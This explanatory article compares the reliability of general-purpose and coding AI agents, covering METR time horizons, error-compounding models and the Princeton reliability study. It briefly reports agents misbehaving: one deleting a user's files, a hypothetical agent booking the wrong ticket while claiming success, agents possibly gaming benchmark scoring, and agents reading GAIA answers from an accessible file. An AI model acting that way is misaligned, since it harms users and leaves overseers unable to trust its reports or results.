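# The reliability of general-purpose AI agents on long tasks, compared with coding agents

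## Coding agents, general-purpose agents and what is being compared

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to reach a person's goal. A coding agent writes, runs and changes software. A general-purpose agent takes on any other task a person delegates, such as email, bookings, shopping, spreadsheets or office paperwork. Companies sell both kinds, and agents finish long programming jobs more reliably than long errands or long office tasks. How big that difference is, and whether it is shrinking, depends heavily on what one compares, because the two kinds of product share many parts.

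Agents differ from chatbots in that they act. In an example from Ortutay (2026), *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, a chatbot can help someone word a reply to a coworker, while an agent could, at least in theory, receive the coworker's message, work out a reply and send it on its own.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or click a button on its own. The software around it, called the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), carries out these actions. The scaffold gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and runs it in a loop.

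*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and details such as the folder the agent is working in. The model's response is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, so the next response takes the result into account. A single user request can set off hundreds of these cycles.

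The text grows with every cycle, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so late in a long job the agent is working from a condensed record of its earlier steps.

The loop ends when the model produces a closing message, and that message can be wrong. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

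Developers can swap the model and keep the scaffold. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex scaffold can run any model behind a compatible interface. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together. In a separate post about programming sessions that last several hours, Anthropic engineers report that the scaffold's design substantially affects the results. Their own version divides the work between a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The scaffold may therefore be the cause of a poor result that people blame on the model.

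A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Model output varies from run to run, so an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, and careful testers repeat each task several times. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* compares the usual procedure to a student's exam: testers give the agent a large body of code and a time limit, then count how many tests pass. Benchmarks for web tasks need a different kind of rule. In WebArena, a set of browser tasks, the scoring software checks the website's own records to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page alone is weak evidence of one.

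### A bug and a cancelled flight

Suppose an online shop's login page lets people in when they leave the password box empty, and a programmer asks a coding agent in one line to fix it. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* follows a similar request. The agent reads several files to find the code that handles logins, then runs the existing tests (small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should) to see what fails. It edits the code and runs the tests again. An automatic style checker finds a problem, so the agent fixes that too, runs the tests once more and packages the change. The programmer can then read the change and accept or reject it before any customer sees it.

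Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's Thursday evening flight to Boston, where she has a hotel room for that night and a meeting at nine on Friday. She asks her personal agent to sort things out. The agent has to find the booking in her email and the meeting in her calendar, search for seats, compare arriving at midnight with leaving at dawn, change the hotel and perhaps warn a colleague.

Two products launched in September 2026 are meant for this sort of request. One is Meta's Muse. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can open a browser, fill in forms and keep working after the user closes the app, and it asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything. It can pay with a one-time card number, which keeps the real card details hidden. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose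 personal AI agent set to impact travel* describes the agent arranging transport and accommodation from start to finish, including payment.

The other product is OpenAI's Dots. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that each agent has its own computer in the cloud, which the owner can open at any time to see what the agent is doing, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Actions that could affect the owner's accounts must first pass an automatic review. *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the owner must approve purchases and must change passwords personally.

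A traveller who asks an agent to find a flight has no set of tests to run on the answer. Whether a 6 a.m. connection through Newark is a good choice depends on how she feels about early flights, who is paying and how much the meeting matters, and she may never have written any of this down.

OpenAI released a general-purpose browser agent, Operator, in January 2025, before releasing the command-line version of its coding agent, Codex, that April. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes the browser agent as looking at web pages and typing, clicking and scrolling on them.

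### One model, two kinds of work

Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI also sells for programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as a leading one for computer use, browsing and software engineering, and tbreak lists filling in online forms and building applications among its advertised uses.

The products overlap as well. Inside OpenAI, Riley reports, Dots start investigating as soon as someone reports a bug, and they turn new designs into working apps. Traffic goes the other way too. OpenAI made Codex for developers, but people began using it for much more than software, as Android Authority notes, and OpenAI has since built it into ChatGPT Work, an agent that produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It makes more sense, then, to compare kinds of task than to compare brands. (Muse complicates any comparison of brands further, since it runs on Meta's own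 model, Muse Spark. A contest between Muse and Codex would mix up the difference between errands and code with the difference between two companies' models.)

If the same model does both coding and general-purpose work but is more reliable at one, general intelligence is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the difference must come from the tasks, tools, training and supervision. Training can matter even when the model is the same, because it may have had far more practice repairing programs than rebooking flights.

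An agent can fail because of its tools or setting even when it has made no mistake. TechSpot reports that Amazon has blocked Muse's attempts to shop on its site on the grounds that the agent did not identify itself properly. A coding agent working on a programmer's own files does not face this kind of block.

A fair comparison of coding agents and general-purpose agents would give both the same amount of human checking, or none. In *New Paper*, a 2026 post introducing their research on agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish tools that assist a person from tools that work unattended. They give assisting tools a reliability "discount", meaning that these tools can be less reliable because someone reviews their output. A coding assistant that occasionally suggests a wrong variable name is only annoying. Some of the dependability that people see in coding agents may therefore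 come from the programmer who reads each change before accepting it.

### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can do it at all. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the agent succeeds and how limited the harm is when it fails, which together determine whether it can be left to work alone. An average success rate does not capture this. Anthropic's advice on testing makes the same distinction. A new task is first used to test whether agents can do it at all. Once they pass most of the time, the task is used to test whether they can still do it reliably, and the pass rate should then stay close to 100%.

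Rabanser and colleagues start from what people mean when they call a coworker reliable. A reliable coworker gets the same thing right consistently, copes with imperfect conditions, admits to being unsure and tends to make mistakes that someone can fix. The researchers argue that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry arrived at much the same list decades ago, because they needed to know more than average performance. The target in aviation is no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

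The cancelled flight shows why the average success rate is not enough. Two agents that each handle 95 out of 100 rebookings correctly have the same success rate, but they may fail differently in the other five cases. If one reports that it could not find a suitable seat, while the other buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day and says that everything is settled, only the first can be left to work unsupervised. Damaging failures like the second agent's do happen. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) recalls how Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described OpenClaw, another personal agent, deleting files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email.

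Companies describe their agents in terms of both capability and reliability. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* makes a claim about capability when it calls the agents "built to handle everything". Riley reports that OpenAI also tells users to review consequential work because the agents "can still make mistakes", which is a warning about reliability. When it launched Presence, a product for running agents inside businesses, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the challenge for companies was no longer proving that agents can work but making them reliable enough for valuable work. This statement deserves some skepticism because OpenAI was selling a remedy for the problem, but OpenAI was also admitting that its customers still have the problem.

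Approval steps limit the damage an agent can do, but they also leave part of the job to the user. A traveller who has to check the date, the airport and the fare rules before approving a booking saves herself the typing but still has to catch any mistakes.

### Three things "closing the gap" could mean

People who say that general-purpose agents will catch up with coding agents may have any of three measures in mind.

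- **Equal time horizons.** A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, often 50%. The gap is then a ratio: the coding horizon divided by the general one.
- **Equal success on the tasks people actually hand over.** Here the gap is a difference in success rates, with each kind of agent doing its own everyday work.
- **A shrinking lag in months.** The lag is how long ago coding agents had the horizon that general-purpose agents have now.

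These can come apart, as some invented numbers show. Let coding agents have a horizon of 16 hours and general-purpose agents one of 2 hours, so that the ratio is 8. Let the coding horizon have doubled every four months. Going from 2 hours to 16 takes three doublings, so coding agents were at 2 hours twelve months ago, and the lag is a year. In general, for a steady doubling time,

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio).

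Now suppose that programmers typically hand over two-hour jobs, while travellers hand over errands that would take a person fifteen minutes. Each task is one eighth as long as the relevant agent's horizon. If success depends only on a task's length relative to the horizon (a simplification), the two kinds of agent succeed equally often on the work people give them, even though the ratio of their horizons is 8 and the lag is a year.

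Next, let progress speed up, so that both horizons double every two months.

| | Coding horizon | General horizon | Ratio | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 16 hours | 2 hours | 8 | 12 months |
| Six months later | 128 hours | 16 hours | 8 | 6 months |

The lag has halved while the ratio has stayed the same, so general-purpose agents are catching up when the gap is measured in months but not when it is measured as a ratio. The opposite can happen when progress slows down. If the ratio fell to 4 while the doubling time stretched to a year, the lag would eventually settle at two years, leaving general-purpose agents closer by the ratio but further behind in months. The two measures are certain to agree only when the ratio reaches 1, because the lag is then zero at any rate of progress.

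Coding agents and general-purpose agents with equal horizons could still succeed at different rates on the work people give them. A traveller who trusts an agent to handle a cancelled flight may next ask it to plan three weeks in Japan for a family of six, and success rates can fall because the requests have grown. A horizon measured on benchmark tasks may also not account for obstacles such as shopping sites that block agents.

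Which measure to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to hand over an errand this week needs to know the success rate on similar errands and roughly how bad the failures are. The ratio is suited to comparing what agents can do at a single moment. Forecasters tend to like the lag because it lets them use coding agents' past progress to predict when general-purpose agents will reach the same level, but the predicted date is only good if general-purpose agents improve along the same path.

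## How errors build up over a long task

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong than a short one, and small differences in accuracy per step become large differences by the end. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p however the other steps went, and the task succeeds only if all of them do. The chance of success is then

P = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes about 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and less than 1% of 500-step tasks. To complete 90% of the 100-step tasks, it would need a per-step accuracy of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%, which means making about a tenth as many mistakes. Someone who watched ten steps would probably not notice the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy.

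A step here means an action that ruins the task if it goes wrong. Many cycles of an agent's loop do not count as steps, because an agent that opens the wrong file can usually open another one.

### Catching mistakes

Agents can also repair mistakes, as the coding agent in the login example did when the style checker found a problem. If an agent catches and repairs a share c of its slips, only (1 − p)(1 − c) of its steps go wrong for good, and

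P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ.

If the agent with 99% accuracy catches and corrects nine in ten of its errors, lasting errors fall to one step in a thousand, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. An agent that makes an error on one step in ten would also reach about 90% if it caught and corrected 99 of every 100 errors. Good checking can therefore make up for frequent errors, which favours work where mistakes are easy to notice. A failing test can reveal a programming mistake within seconds, whereas a hotel booking for the wrong night may go unnoticed until the guest arrives.

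The formula overstates the benefit of repairs because it assumes they take no extra steps and always work. In practice, the steps needed for a repair can also go wrong, and some errors can't be repaired. For example, an agent that pays for a non-refundable ticket and then notices the date is wrong has still failed.

### When the steps are not independent

One early misunderstanding can make a whole task fail, even if the agent does every later step correctly. Suppose that in one run out of ten, the traveller's agent assumes her nine o'clock meeting is in the evening. It may then search correctly, pick a sensible afternoon flight and pay for it, and she will still miss the meeting. Even if the agent never makes a mistake on the later steps, it can succeed in at most 90% of runs, and checking those steps against the same wrong assumption will not reveal the error.

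Mistakes can also cluster in particular tasks. For example, an agent might average 99% accuracy per step because half its tasks are easy (100% per step) and half are hard (98%). Over 100 steps, it completes all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall, while the simple formula (0.99^100) gives 37%. Over 200 steps, it completes 51%, while the formula gives 13%. Estimates based on average accuracy can therefore understate how often an agent completes long tasks.

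Average success falls with task length in the same way whether an agent makes random slips or lacks certain skills. If one step in a hundred requires something the agent cannot do, 37% of 100-step tasks will happen to contain no such step, and the agent will succeed on those. It will fail the other tasks every time, however, and more careful checking will not help.

When an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, this is mostly because it can do some of those tasks and not others. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, times people and AI agents on the same software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. The figure would have been about 60% if only a task's length affected the odds and each run were independent.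 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The simple formula also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of easy arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain went on to 48. Three more experiments, one with a different model, had results in the same direction. For Qwen3-8B, the drop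 came mostly from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more answers had little effect.

These were small models doing sums, so the size of the drop may not carry over to commercial agents. Still, multiplying out a per-step accuracy measured on short tasks may overestimate reliability on long ones, because p may fall as n grows.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The number of steps in a real task depends on how finely one divides it, so fixing a login page might take five steps or fifty. METR therefore measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is based on this measure. The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks, and METR later enlarged the set to 228.

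METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

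Next, an agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and staff review suspicious passes in case the agent gamed the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is standard in exam statistics, to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply P falls as t grows. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, so that factor is about 1.8.

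The results are much less exact than they look on a chart. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa did not know whether the true figure was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The uncertainty grows as agents improve, because the test set has few long tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

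A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's time. The people METR hires are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code might need far less time. The horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR used. METR's 2025 comparison found horizons for operating software through the screen that were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks.

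METR does not count a task as long just because it involves a lot of repetition. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Its model of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This definition leaves out a common type of errand, in which many short tasks must all succeed. Cancelling twelve subscriptions is a short task by METR's definition, but the customer wants all twelve cancelled, and the chance of that falls with each subscription added.

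### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, provided it has not failed already. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P = 2^(−t/h).

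This is the same pⁿ formula, with each minute counted as a step. An agent with a half-life of one hour has about a 1.2% chance of failing in each minute of the task. Doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This explains how an agent can manage a one-day task and still almost always fail at a one-week task.

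Ord judged that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, although it has one adjustable parameter instead of two, and called for a formal comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People did better than the model predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting themselves. Ord also pointed out that the difference could arise because the human curve pools people of different ability, and the strong ones keep the average up on long tasks.

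*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies both kinds of curve to a different set of problems, mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing programs. The two curves give closely matching rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of the results and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning fails.

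### From 50% to 99%

Few people would hand over a job with a 50% chance of failure, so the horizon at a stricter standard matters more in practice. Each model gives a conversion. For a required success rate q, solving the half-life formula for t gives

t = h × log₂(1/q),

and solving the logistic formula gives

t = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β).

For q = 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by a β of 0.6 gives 2.3, so the horizon has to halve 2.3 times. For q = 99%, it has to halve 7.7 times. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

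| Required success rate | Half-life model | Logistic model, β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | about 1/3 of the 50% horizon (3 h 13 min) | about 1/5 (2 h 1 min) |
| 90% | about 1/7 (1 h 31 min) | about 1/13 (47 min) |
| 99% | about 1/69 (9 min) | about 1/200 (3 min) |

On tasks longer than the horizon, the half-life model instead predicts a lower chance of success than the logistic model. For a 40-hour task, this agent's predicted chance is 6% under the half-life model and 23% under the logistic model.

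In practice, success rates fall with task length at different rates for different agents. Ord notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR's figures give a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth as long. Extending the Opus 4.6 curve to 99% gives a horizon of around 20 seconds, but this figure shouldn't be taken literally because nobody has measured it.

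Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no agent could score 99%. Even the 80% horizon is only partly a measurement, because METR reads it off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon.

In March 2026, METR published a note on how far its modelling choices affect its results. The logistic curve it fits predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, but agents do occasionally fail them, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. But its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the agent's results. Across recent models, reasonable alternative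 curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Some critics think the 80% horizon is off by much more. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used a statistical model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes on a task drawn at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate. Moss first argued that METR's figure describes the average task. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, since they fit it to all the tasks, and Moss withdrew that part of the criticism. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's for recent systems. The two models probably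 disagree partly because Moss treated experts' estimates of task length like measured times, which makes equally long tasks look more varied than they are.

The 80% horizon can still help compare agents on the same tasks. But someone who wants to know whether an agent will get a particular 30-minute job right four times out of five should test it on jobs of that kind.

### Whether the hazard falls during a task

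Ord's model became the subject of a proper test in January 2026. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machines, to METR's data. It adds a shape parameter k to the half-life model:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant when k = 1. It rises over time when k is above 1, as with a car part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1, so an agent that has survived the early stages becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found k to be below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

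In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption that the hazard rate is constant. If k is below 1, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on very short ones. With k = 0.6, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about half a minute, compared with nine minutes under the half-life model. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted about equally well, each doing better for seven of the 14 models. Ord reports that the two curves nonetheless differ twentyfold on the 99% horizon, though the size of the difference depends on the fitted slopes. With k and β both at 0.6, it is about sixfold. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

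The evidence that agents become less likely to fail at any given moment as a task goes on is weaker than either of them suggested. In the earlier example of an agent with easy and hard tasks, the hazard was constant within each task, but average success levelled off on longer tasks because the agent was still succeeding only at the easy ones. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard was falling. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

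Zhao proves that if the 80% horizon on a logistic curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is with β = 0.6, exactly the same curve can come from a hazard that is constant within each task but varies between tasks, one that falls during each task, or one that rises. More data of the same kind would not show which of these produced the curve. Repeated runs of each task help because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao cites an anonymous team that used them to correct METR's data and got values of k above 1, which would mean a rising hazard. But this correction assumes that the early part of a long task is as easy as the same steps would be on their own, and the arithmetic experiments contradicted that assumption.

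The half-life model still works as a rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon. It is a poor way to decide whether to let an agent keep going, because the data do not show whether an agent that has done well for six hours is now more likely to finish or to start failing.

### Whether longer for people means harder for AI

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. When METR compared fields in 2025, it considered this link too weak on any benchmark where β was below 0.25 for more than half the models. A β of 0.25 means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28.

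Questions about videos failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, which mostly reflects how little a video's length matters. METR suspects that a question about a long film takes about as many steps as a question about a short clip, so a longer video gives errors no more chance to build up. Video length is a poor measure of human working time, since people can skip ahead, so METR ran a second test that counted only the segments needed for the answer. It again found little or no link between length and accuracy.

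Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, though expensive jobs presumably take longer. Kwa still had no explanation for this in January 2026.

On METR's own tasks, the link between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI is strong overall but uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. They then let difficulty follow a flexible curve, whereas the standard version assumes it rises steadily with each doubling of human time. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily. Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one on all 12 measures they tried, although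 the improvement came mainly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the two versions give nearly the same results.

Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This complicates measuring the gap between coding agents and general-purpose agents as a ratio of horizons. A ratio of 8 could reflect almost no difference in ability between horizons of 3 and 24 minutes, but would reflect a substantial one between 2 and 16 hours. Results on software tasks can't establish whether web errands or office work also have a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

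Across general work, the time a task takes a person may be only weakly linked to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that holds up, a time horizon for office work is unreliable, and success rates on the tasks themselves better show how far general-purpose agents lag behind coding agents.

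Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are probably too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest, and this inflates the horizons of the best agents. METR's rough correction would reduce those agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The choice of tasks matters even more, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over 7.

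Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that difficulty might not keep rising steadily on longer tasks, and that the curve could flatten again or become unusually steep.

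## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A time horizon is calculated from an agent's average success rate, which doesn't show whether the agent can repeat a success on the same task. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both average 50%, but people can learn which tasks the first agent solves and give it only those. Choosing tasks this way doesn't help with the second agent, because it is equally likely to fail on all of them.

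Running each task several times distinguishes the two agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

| | Average success | pass@10 | pass^10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always solves half its tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows an agent's true chance of success on a task. Testers therefore run the task n times, count the successes c, and work out what would happen if they drew k of those runs at random:

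pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in four out of five runs on a task. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on models that write code, and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 set of simulated customer-service conversations. Each measure suits the work it came from. A programmer can ask for ten attempts at a fix and keep one that passes the tests, but an airline needs each refund to be correct the first time.

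Real agents can differ almost as sharply as the invented ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business requests, such as changing an order or updating an insurance claim. A second model played the customer, and software checked the company's records at the end. Each agent attempted each request 20 times. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open model, had nearly the same average, 58% and 57%. But Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on 47% of the requests, and Kimi-K3 on only 18%. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of them at least once, so for most requests its success was a matter of luck. (Some of that luck lay with the simulated customer, whose wording also changed from run to run.)

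### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure reliability separately from average success. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, turns the four qualities they look for in a reliable coworker into measurable dimensions, with twelve metrics between them:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, involve similar actions and cost similar amounts.
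- Robustness is whether an agent keeps succeeding when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm follows when it does.

The formula for outcome consistency, the part of consistency that concerns success and failure, is

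C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p is the share of runs that succeeded on each one. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric ignores whether the agent is any good. An agent with an even chance on every task would average about 0.2, since five runs can never split evenly.

For calibration, one of the predictability metrics, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. The researchers sort the tasks into bands by confidence and compute

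P = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |y − c|,

where n is the number of tasks in a band, N is the total, y is the share of the band's tasks that succeeded and c is the agent's average confidence in that band. An agent that is 90% confident about everything and succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.7. One that is 60% confident about everything and succeeds 60% of the time scores a perfect 1, although its confidence gives no hint about which results to check. The study therefore has a separate metric, discrimination, for whether successes get higher confidence than failures.

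The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, whose 165 open-ended assistant tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after other researchers found errors in 24 others. Each model attempted each task five times, with temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, at zero where possible. The team also wrote five rewordings of each task, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

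Over 24 months of releases, average success rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers think structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but say that differences in difficulty or test design could also explain the gap.

Progress was uneven across the dimensions. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Outcome consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task, so their runs vary more. Across runs, agents chose a similar mix of actions but carried them out in different orders. Most handled failing tools well, but some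 still had trouble when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stayed the same or got worse on GAIA.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, still covered the same 15 models in late November 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The website also describes two corrections since the preprint. The earlier consistency formula gave zero to any task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Agents working on GAIA had also been able to find the answers in a file they could open and on public websites, until the team blocked access to both.

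Reliability has risen slowly partly because of how it is scored. On Princeton's leaderboard, average success ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent still scores 0.69 because failing every time counts as consistent, and robustness compares an agent only with its own normal performance. Outcome consistency is easier to interpret. Its best score is 0.87, which an agent would get if all five runs had the same result on four-fifths of the tasks and one run in five differed on each of the rest. That is a fairly high failure rate for an agent meant to work unattended.

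Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, that they used only one scaffold for each, and that other metrics would be defensible. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Running models at a temperature of zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise success. The biggest limitation for a comparison with coding agents is that neither benchmark consists of programming work. The team plans to test the scaffolds of coding agents such as Codex later.

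### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

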